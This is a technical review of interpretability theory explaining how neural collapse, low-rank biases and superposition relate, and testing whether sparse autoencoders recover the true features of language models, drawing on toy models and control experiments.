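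Part of the first trend may come from how Wu and Papyan measured it. They divided the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between means, instead of the usual second power. Multiplying all of a model's representations by 10 would therefore reduce this measure by a factor of 100. They did observe that the class means grew longer with width and training. Abrahao, who had used the same measure in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that it produced a false scaling trend there.

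Abrahao's newer measurements avoid the problem by splitting the total variance into shares. They cover 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using the second-to-last layer on Wikipedia text. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the variance, though GPT-2 XL was an outlier at 69 percent. Full collapse would reduce this share to zero. Another 4 to 13 percent came from differences between tokens in the same category, and 4 to 12 percent from differences between ten broad categories of tokens. The shares had no consistent trend with model size, so larger models don't seem to be closer to collapse.

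Abrahao also proves a lower bound on the variance within a category of two tokens, such as "is" and "are":

$$D\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

Here $D$ is the variance of the representations, $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, $R$ is an upper bound on the distance between the two tokens' output weight vectors, and $I$ measures how much the context reveals about the choice between the tokens. To change its choice, the model must move the representation along the difference between those vectors. If the tokens are equally common and the context almost determines which one is correct, then $D$ must be at least about $2.8/R^2$.

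Mapping every "is" to one point and every "are" to another would satisfy this bound, so it prevents a whole category from collapsing to a single point but not an individual token. It also doesn't explain why differences between contexts account for so much of the variance. Across categories, $I$ predicted the distance between token means but not the total variance.

### Collapse and shared attributes

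Ambiguity matters less for long contexts. Nearly every context of several hundred tokens occurs only once, so it has a single continuation in the training data, and a model that memorized the text could in principle collapse. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this case with small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique ID, a color word and a shape word. There are two colors and four shapes, and each of the eight combinations is a separate label. The labels do not encode the fact that a red circle and a red square share a color.

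After 30 passes through the data, the representations nevertheless reflected the shared colors and shapes. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened, and the eight labels had moved toward a symmetric arrangement in which a red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. The largest models showed the most structure early in training and later came closest to the symmetric arrangement. In two more complex languages, structure also peaked early and then weakened, though in one of them very narrow models kept more of it.

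The linear theory of matrix products suggests why gradient descent learns the attributes first. A simplex of eight labels has seven equally strong directions. One separates the colors, three separate the shapes, and three capture what is specific to each combination of color and shape. In a linear model with one input per word, the correlations between inputs and labels have singular values of about 0.14 for the color direction and 0.10 for the shape directions. The last three directions depend on the unique IDs and have singular values of only about 0.01. From small initial weights, gradient descent would learn the shared attributes long before it memorized the IDs.

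A linear probe could still identify the color perfectly after full collapse. But it would do equally well on any division of the eight labels, because a linear classifier can split the corners of a simplex into any groups. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network represents color as a feature.

Zhao and colleagues note that their models saw the same data many times, while language models usually see each text about once. Abrahao's measurements of real training runs suggest that language models don't follow the same path all the way. In Pythia models, the share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps and later fell to about 6 percent. In four of six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a different model family, had a similar early peak, decline and partial recovery. The share may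 have fallen because the variance between contexts grew faster, without the categories moving closer together.

For a fully collapsed classifier, a sparse autoencoder would need only one direction per class, with one active on each input. This dictionary is sparse but contains nothing beyond the labels. If a language model collapsed this way, the dictionary would have more directions than the model has dimensions, but each would represent only a next token. The large variance between contexts leaves room for many other features, such as the language or topic of a text. Measuring the variance doesn't show whether the model represents these features as sparse combinations of directions or in a denser form.

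Interpretability researchers also often study layers well before the last one, and the labels have less influence on those layers. In most of Zhao and colleagues' models, the symmetric arrangement of the labels was strongest near the output, but the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

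## How low rank and superposition fit together

Several of the biases described so far reduce the number of dimensions a network uses. Superposition seems to conflict with this, because it fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. If training strongly favoured low rank, one might expect it to leave too few dimensions for the large dictionaries of directions that interpretability researchers look for.

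Low rank and superposition are compatible because rank is the number of linearly independent directions, not the total number of directions. A plane has two dimensions, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to each other, or a thousand directions at smaller angles. Let the directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$ of $n$ features be the columns of a matrix $W$. If they all lie in an $r$-dimensional space, both $W$ and $W^\top W$, the matrix of overlaps $w_i\cdot w_j$ between all pairs of features, have rank at most $r$, however large $n$ is. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that every way of putting features into superposition corresponds to a low-rank matrix of this form. Superposition is therefore itself a low-rank structure, and lowering the rank increases interference between features.

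### How much the features interfere

Projecting an activation vector onto $w_i$ gives the value of feature $i$ plus a contribution from every other active feature:

$$w_i\cdot h=f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j),$$

for directions of length 1. Two random directions in $r$ dimensions have an average overlap of zero and a mean squared overlap of $1/r$. If $k$ other features are active, each with value 1, the unwanted sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/r}$. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same kind of estimate in their theory of trained toy models.

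Suppose 40 out of 100,000 features are active, and a reading above ½ counts as "present". If the noise is roughly Gaussian, the number of false alarms depends on $r$ as follows:

| Dimensions $r$ | Noise | Absent features that read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 | about 570 |
| 256 | 0.40 | about 10,000 |

With 4,096 dimensions, a false alarm occurs on about one input in 50, but with 256 dimensions, false alarms outnumber the real features by more than 200 to 1. Adding more features barely affects the noise in any one reading, but it creates more chances for a false alarm.

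When features far outnumber dimensions, arranging their directions carefully barely reduces the mean squared overlap between them. For $n$ unit vectors in $r$ dimensions, this mean is at least $(n-r)/(r(n-1))$. With 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.3 percent below the value for random directions.

Real layers use some dimensions more than others, so the value of $r$ depends on how rank is defined. If a share $p_i$ of the directions' total squared length lies along the $i$-th axis, the mean squared overlap is $\sum_ip_i^2$, and the effective number of dimensions is $1/\sum_ip_i^2$. If half of the squared length in a 4,096-dimensional layer is spread evenly over 16 dimensions and the other half evenly over the rest, $r$ by this measure is only about 64, and the noise with 40 active features is 0.79.

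But a network doesn't have to read a feature along the feature's own direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, stress that a feature's direction needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, not to their directions. In the example, readout vectors that give less weight to the 16 crowded dimensions reduce the noise to about 0.10 again. This works only if the other dimensions carry little noise of their own. A few dominant singular values therefore do much less harm than a true loss of dimensions, and the measured spectra of trained models mostly show dominant values rather than lost dimensions.

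### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then restore it. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

and training minimizes $\sum_iI_i(x_i-x_i')^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

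Without the ReLU, the best network gives perpendicular directions to the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the network does the same if the features are dense. As they become sparser, it represents more than $m$ of them, starting with the less important ones. At first it arranges these in antipodal pairs, in which the two features have opposite directions.

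Shi and colleagues work out the simplest case, with two binary features in one dimension and $h=f_1-f_2$. If only one feature is present, the other's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present and cancel in $h$. If each feature is independently present 5 percent of the time, the total expected squared error is $2\times0.05^2=0.005$. Storing one feature perfectly and always predicting zero for the other gives an error of 0.05, ten times as much. The ReLU is essential, because a linear readout of $h$ can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

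How often a feature occurs also affects how much space it gets. In two dimensions, the vectors for five equally important features that are each active 5 percent of the time form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer, the other four vectors moved toward it. Once that feature was rare enough, its vector collapsed to zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

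Guo and colleagues studied the same model with 10,000 equally frequent features, 50 of them active on average. In narrow networks, some features got vectors of substantial length and the rest got vectors of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. The number of represented features always exceeded the width. Wide enough networks represented every feature.

This happens because dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the width, while representing it causes interference that shrinks as the width grows. Guo and colleagues find that the two balance at a width of roughly $k\log(n/k)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $k$ is the average number active. For 40 active features out of 100,000, this is about 313, up to a constant factor. A layer with 256 effective dimensions would be near the point where dropping features gives a lower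 error, and it would drop the rarest first. A strong enough bias toward low rank could therefore reduce the number of features the layer represents, as well as add noise.

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses a similar formula to estimate that Pythia-410M, a small language model, can hold about 27 features per dimension. According to Guo and colleagues, the same work found that when small models are trained to imitate a larger one, the loss of those narrower than a critical width can't fall below a certain floor. It attributes the floor to features that the small models had to drop.

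### Sharing dimensions or dropping features

A low-rank solution can either drop features or let them overlap. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a model in which a single statistic of the data determines whether overlap pays. The target is $\sum_iv_ix_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network has too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis $\kappa$, which here is just the average of $x_i^4$. The expected loss, apart from an additive constant that doesn't affect training, is

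$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\left(\|w_i\|^2-v_i\right)^2+2\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first sum measures how well the network captures each feature's own effect. The second measures the false effects that overlaps create when two features are active together.

Gaussian features have kurtosis $\kappa=3$, which gives both sums a weight of 2. The loss is then twice the squared distance between $W^\top W$ and the diagonal matrix of importances. The best approximation of rank $m$ to a diagonal matrix keeps its $m$ largest entries, so the network represents the $m$ most important features separately and drops the rest. A kurtosis below 3 gives the same result. Above 3, overlaps add relatively less to the loss, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

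Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are $\pm1/\sqrt p$, then its kurtosis is $\kappa=1/p$, and sharing dimensions becomes beneficial when $p$ falls below one third. Features share dimensions if their importance is between $2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a cutoff that depends on the width. More important features get their own dimensions, and less important ones get none. The top of this range is 4.5 times the bottom at $p=0.1$, and about 50 times at $p=0.01$.

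Scherlis and colleagues also define the capacity of a feature, which is the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2},\qquad \sum_iC_i\le\operatorname{rank}(W).$$

Each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of ½, and each feature in the pentagon has ⅖. Superposition thus divides the available rank into smaller shares without reducing it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models use nearly the whole rank of $W$. Lower rank would leave their features with smaller shares.

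### How wide a layer must be

The number of dimensions needed to read out all the features depends on the readout method and on how often it may fail. Garg and colleagues consider a single linear readout that must work for every combination of up to $k$ active features. In the worst case, the overlaps all push a reading in the same direction, so the interference can reach $k$ times the typical overlap. Keeping this below a fixed error $\epsilon$ requires overlaps below about $\epsilon/k$. Random overlaps are around $1/\sqrt r$, so the width $r$ must grow like $k^2$. They prove that a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough and that no choice of directions and linear readouts can do much better. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much either.

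Most inputs are not the worst case. On a typical input the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the interference grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$. For random directions and any one fixed set of $k$ active features, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a width of

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

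keeps every reading within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there is no other noise. For $k=40$, $n=100{,}000$, $\epsilon=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 5,400 dimensions. The corresponding calculation for random directions and the worst case gives about 350,000, which is more than one dimension per feature. A network that can tolerate rare failures can therefore have much lower rank than one that must handle every combination.

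Nonlinear methods need even less width. As in sparse regression, L1 minimization can recover the features exactly from a width of order $k\log(n/k)$, even in the worst case, if the directions are suitable. It searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole activation vector, whereas a linear readout handles each feature separately. A neuron in the next layer has only a linear readout followed by an activation function. According to Vompa, transformers can in principle carry out iterative sparse recovery. They could then store features too densely for a linear probe or a standard SAE's one-step encoder to read.

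### Computing with stored features

A layer also has to compute new features, which takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that output logical ANDs of pairs of binary features. If only a few features are active at a time, storing $N$ of them takes a width of order $\log N$. A network that can be set to compute any ordered list of $N$ ANDs needs at least order $N\log N$ bits of parameters, which requires a width of order $\sqrt{N\log N}$ if the number of layers and the precision are fixed. Ignoring constant factors, a million features take about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 to compute.

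This suggests that low-rank weights limit computation more directly than storage. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but about 2.1 million numbers determine a rank-256 matrix of that size. If the number of parameters limits computation, the low-rank matrix can compute about an eighth as many arbitrary new features.

The bound applies to architectures that must handle any list of ANDs, so a network that computes one particular set may need less. Hänni and colleagues found that certain random one-layer networks make all pairwise ANDs linearly readable. Finding an AND with a probe therefore doesn't show that training produced it or that later layers use it.

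### What selects superposition

In the toy models, superposed solutions have a lower loss than the alternatives. The training data is sparse by design, and the loss falls with each feature the network reconstructs. Any optimizer that minimizes this loss well should therefore end up with superposition, so the toy models don't demonstrate an implicit bias toward it.

Guo and colleagues show that when features are sparse enough, a solution without superposition is never the best one. A network that represents $m$ independent features along perpendicular directions can add one more feature directly opposite an existing one. If each feature is active with a small probability $p$, the gain is of order $p$, while the new errors are of order $p^2$, because they occur only when both features in that pair are active.

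*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) bounds how much superposition can lower the loss. Its network resembles the toy model but has no bias and raises each output to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. When the power is three and there are $m$ hidden dimensions, the best solution without superposition lowers the loss by order $pm$ relative to always predicting zero. If there are more than $m^3$ features and $p$ is below $1/m^3$, the best superposed solution lowers it by order $pm^3$. For $m=10$, that is 100 times as much, up to constant factors. For denser features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The theorem describes the best possible weights and does not prove that gradient descent finds them.

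Whether features share neurons can also depend on the form of the loss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With the squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

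Training can still influence which features are represented and how they are arranged. In Guo and colleagues' narrow networks, the features that got vectors were statistically no different from those that didn't, so chance must have decided between them. Elhage and colleagues had to train some of their two-dimensional models several times and keep the best, because gradient descent often ended in a worse arrangement. Random starting weights can also make features share a neuron when there is room to separate them, as described earlier. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as likely in real networks too, but calls its results on geometry and learning dynamics much more uncertain.

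### Weight decay can reduce superposition

Weight decay on $W$ penalizes $\|W\|_F^2$, which equals the nuclear norm of $W^\top W$. This norm can differ between solutions of the same rank. In 30 dimensions, if 30 features have perpendicular unit vectors, then $W^\top W$ has 30 eigenvalues equal to 1 and a nuclear norm of 30. If 60 features form antipodal pairs along the same 30 directions, it has 30 nonzero eigenvalues equal to 2 and a nuclear norm of 60. Both matrices have rank 30, so a preference for low rank would not favour either, but weight decay favours the one with fewer features.

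Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, confirmed this effect in toy models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the number of represented features was close to the number of dimensions. Rare features were dropped first, because representing them reduces the loss less than representing common ones but requires vectors of similar length. With weaker weight decay, the networks represented more features. To represent nearly all of them, Liu and colleagues used negative weight decay, which pulls every vector's length toward 1, so the strong superposition in those runs was partly imposed.

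Their features were independent of each other, so every overlap added noise. In real text, some words often occur together, and overlaps between their vectors can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The vector for "December" overlapped with that for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network restore the other. Each Beatle's name was nearly unreadable when it appeared alone but fairly readable in context.

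Such solutions exploit low rank in the data. If the feature values vary mainly along $m$ directions, projecting onto those directions reconstructs them well, and the squared length of $W$ is $m$. Giving each of $n$ features its own unit vector and filtering out the interference with a ReLU raises the squared length to $n$, so weight decay favours the projection. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

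Whether weight decay reduces superposition thus depends partly on how one counts represented features. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than ½. A pure projection of 10,000 words onto 800 dimensions gives vectors a root-mean-square length of 0.28, so most words would fail this test even if a readout could recover them from context.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) claims that weight decay packs features more densely. With a weight decay of at least 0.5, about 4.3 directions in parameter space were enough to describe the solutions learned for the same tasks, compared with 6.3 at 0.3. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weight decay instead reduced the number of features while the number of dimensions stayed the same. The two results sound like opposites, but weight decay can have either effect. The number of features per dimension increases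 only when weight decay reduces the number of dimensions and keeps the features.

### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the token's vector in the output layer as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, as it does for random directions in $m$ dimensions. If the vectors had stayed within a fixed number of dimensions, the overlaps would have stopped shrinking as the models got wider. The output layers therefore show superposition without a collapse to low rank.

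Some overlap between token vectors is unavoidable in language models, because they have tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions. The result is also little evidence about features in earlier layers. But unlike the toy models, language models don't need negative weight decay to represent nearly every token. Liu and colleagues did not study why, but they suggest that the cross-entropy loss may contribute, since a rare token's vector can lower the loss by pointing away from contexts where the token doesn't belong, which a zero vector cannot do.

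In other layers, nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate their number. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train an SAE and compute each dictionary direction's share of the total activation. They estimate the number of features as the exponential of the entropy of these shares, then divide it by the number of neurons. Effective rank applies the same entropy formula to singular values, so it counts dimensions instead of features. If a layer's effective rank halves while its number of features stays the same, each dimension holds twice as many features.

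The estimate depends on the SAE, whose training penalizes dense descriptions, but in toy models it correlated at 0.94 with a measure based on the known features. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered the estimate. During grokking, the estimate fell sharply when the network began to generalize. Compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most about one effective feature per neuron, probably because their inputs were not sparse.

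## From the theorems to dictionary-like features

No theorem shows that ordinary training gives a network dictionary-like features. One can still combine the results on implicit bias into an argument for expecting them:

1. When many parameter settings fit the training data, gradient descent prefers sparse or low-rank ones.
2. It keeps this preference in large nonlinear networks, which engineers train with Adam or Muon on text that the network mostly sees once.
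3. The preference applies to the activations on each input as well as to the parameters.
4. The activations are sparse along the directions that represent features.
5. There can be more of these directions than dimensions.
6. Only one dictionary describes the activations so sparsely, so an SAE that finds a sparse description has found the network's features.

If all six statements were true, the way networks learn would explain why SAEs work. The first is a theorem for several simplified models, but the other five need separate support.

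### New data and modern optimizers

The bias can persist in nonlinear networks. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023) trained wide two-layer ReLU networks from very small weights without weight decay. The number of distinct neurons grew only in proportion to the number of training examples, however wide the network was. Researchers have measured trends toward simpler weights in deeper networks, but there is no comparable theorem for them.

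Training on vast amounts of new text is a bigger change, because most of the theorems describe a choice among solutions that fit the data perfectly. A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens makes almost 1,900 predictions per parameter, and it can't get them all right. Some choice remains, because different parameter settings can compute the same function with different hidden activations. The bias toward few neuron directions survived training on one random example at a time in the experiment by Tsikouras and colleagues, but it was only temporary in the two-neuron network of Li, Li and colleagues. Nobody has shown which case is closer to a language model.

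The optimizer also matters. Simon and colleagues report that gradient flow with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss closely matches the training path of realistic networks for several optimizers, when each step uses the full dataset. Researchers haven't fully extended this description to the stochastic and adaptive methods used to train large models. Adam and Muon favor dense solutions in some simplified models, so we can't safely assume that the bias of gradient descent carries over.

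### Few neurons or few active neurons

The L1 norm over neurons and the L1 penalty in an SAE measure different things. The norm counts each neuron's size once, however often the neuron fires, while the SAE's penalty counts a direction each time it is active.

Suppose a layer has to record which of 1,024 towns a text is about. It could use one direction per town, with one active at a time, or it could number the towns in binary and use ten directions, with five active on average. The binary code needs about a hundredth as many directions, but five times as many are active at once. A bias toward few neurons would favor the binary code, while dictionary-like features correspond to one direction per town. Because these two kinds of sparsity can conflict, the claim that the bias also applies to activations is a large extension of the theorems.

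ReLU transformers have sparse activations, but the explanations for this are separate from the L1 and low-rank theorems, and the sparsity also appears with random data. Some results on implicit bias concern hidden representations. According to Simon and colleagues, Ziyin and Chuang proved in 2025 that SGD's implicit bias makes different deep linear networks learn similar representations. However, similar representations need not be sparse.

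### Which directions, and how many

The input coordinates that diagonal networks favor can't outnumber the dimensions, and neither can the singular directions that products of matrices favor.

Most SAE research is on the residual stream, whose coordinates are poor candidates for features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found these coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, so sparsity along them would be of little use even if training produced it.

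MLP neurons are better candidates for dictionary elements, since their output vectors can outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. But a bias toward few distinct neurons would shrink this dictionary. In the toy models of superposition, extra features appear because storing them lowers the loss. The biases therefore allow more features than dimensions, but none of the theorems shows that they cause this.

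### Other sources of the same sparsity

Even if this argument fails, a network's activations may have a sparse description for other reasons, most obviously because the data is sparse. A sentence mentions very few of the things that sentences can mention, and word frequencies follow a power law, so most words are rare.

Sparse and interpretable features can come from text without any neural network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) describes a 2012 study by Murphy and others, who built word vectors from counts of which words occur together. In a test of how interpretable the vectors' dimensions were, precision was 92 percent for a sparse version and 46 percent for a standard version based on singular value decomposition. The two versions did about equally well at predicting human behavior and brain activity.

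The loss, which can reward superposition, and the activation function are other possible sources.

Finally, the SAE produces sparsity itself. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, by minimizing

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\| ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector $x$, and $f_i$ is the activation of dictionary direction $d_i$. Consider one feature of size $s$ whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The SAE chooses the activation $f$ that minimizes $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is

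$$f=\max\left(s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a feature of size 1 shrinks to 0.75 and a feature of size 0.2 disappears. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda=5$, after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this setting would remove any such feature that makes up less than 0.15 percent of the average squared length. Many small features could disappear, so the description would look sparser than the activations are.

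### SAEs on untrained transformers

If learning creates dictionary-like features, SAEs should find far fewer of them in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several random versions. Some versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and another had the weights from before training.

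They also included a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents (the SAE's dictionary entries), then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. High scores are therefore possible without learned weights, but only if each token keeps the same vector. An untrained transformer's residual stream still carries information about the current token. This information is extremely sparse because each position holds only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens.

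Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Training thus changes what the latents represent, which the usual scores don't capture. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models, and they cite work on chess by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

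In a smaller experiment, Heap and colleagues tried to separate the data's contribution to sparsity from the network's. They generated one dataset from sparse features and another from Gaussian noise, and passed both through a random two-layer ReLU network. Before the network, SAEs could describe the data generated from sparse features much more sparsely than the noise. After it, most of this difference was gone, and even the outputs from noise had fairly sparse descriptions. The architecture can therefore create some of the sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture matters more in transformers.

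### SAEs with random directions

A second kind of control keeps the trained language model but limits what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

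| Test | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constraint is weaker than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. These SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal about the network.

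In a stricter test that fixed the directions completely at their random values, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Concept detection did not get worse, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both versions at one sparsity level (0.50 is chance). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

A random dictionary can also explain a surprising amount of variance. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a vector from the random directions that align with it best. If their squared cosines with the vector add up to $s$, their best combination explains roughly $s/(1+s)$ of it. For the best 160 of 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, $s$ is about 0.7, so they explain about 40 percent of a vector that has no structure. The fully trained SAE explains 85 percent, which shows that the activations have structure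 that learned directions can capture, though the network may not use those directions.

### Can an SAE find the true dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. By the formula above, a random dictionary of this size would explain about 60 percent. The fourth design, TopK, keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, and it recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the dictionary, but the other three designs learned different ones.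 When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true dictionary is the only optimal one under certain conditions. Features must be so rare that two are almost never active at once, the SAE must have exactly as many latents as features, and no two feature directions may be less than 90 degrees apart. The last condition limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension, whereas SAEs often have 32 or 64 latents per dimension.

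If several features are active at once, an SAE can have the right directions and still give the wrong values. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, feature 1 has its own dimension, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. Their true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, so the SAE gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, making feature 1 look like the strongest when it is actually the weakest.

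An SAE with more latents than there are features has a further problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that it can then reconstruct the data perfectly without learning any true feature. For a simple case, let the true features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let an SAE have three latents with directions

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,1).$$

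If each latent's activation is the ReLU of the input's projection onto that latent's direction, this SAE reconstructs every nonnegative combination of the two features exactly. Yet each of its directions is at least 45 degrees from both features.

A sparsity penalty doesn't always fix this. If each feature has the value 1 when present, the activations of the true dictionary add up to 1 for one feature and 2 for both, while those of the wrong dictionary add up to 1.41 in either case. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the wrong dictionary when more than 41 percent of the inputs that contain at least one of the features contain both, so SAEs find the right features only if they occur together rarely enough.

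Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the SAE's directions at features known beforehand, which improved recovery in their tests. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a more positive result. Under its conditions, a minimal set of features can be identified even if their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions. One condition is that no data point contains more than a fixed number of features. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, because its features are unknown.

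### Features that fit the picture badly

In a dictionary of separate directions, each feature has one dimension, but some concepts need more. Engels and others found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE could give each day its own direction and activate one at a time, because neighboring days are 51 degrees apart, far enough for a threshold to separate them. This would be sparse and easy to label, but it wouldn't show that the seven directions form a cycle, which the model could use to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

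*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts. ReLU latents work well only if a flat boundary can separate a concept from the others. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A new design without these two restrictions found some of the concepts the others missed. So different SAEs can produce different dictionaries from the same network, and a theory of training would have to explain which one, if any, the network uses.

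Common features are another difficulty. A model might represent whether a text is formal, which could apply to half of all tokens, and an SAE incurs a penalty on each of those tokens. In the two-feature example, the wrong dictionary has a lower penalty than the correct one once two independent features are each present on more than about 59 percent of inputs.

The SAE results of Templeton and colleagues don't rule out such features. Their SAEs had up to 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The unexplained variance could come from rare features that the SAEs missed, features with several dimensions, dense features or noise, and we can't tell which from the share of variance alone.

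### When researchers impose sparsity

Ordinary training doesn't seem to minimize the complexity of a network's circuits, because forcing the network to be sparse can make them much smaller. Gao and colleagues compared their weight-sparse transformers with ordinary ones that reached a similar training loss. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the weight-sparse models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which shows that the model depended on it.

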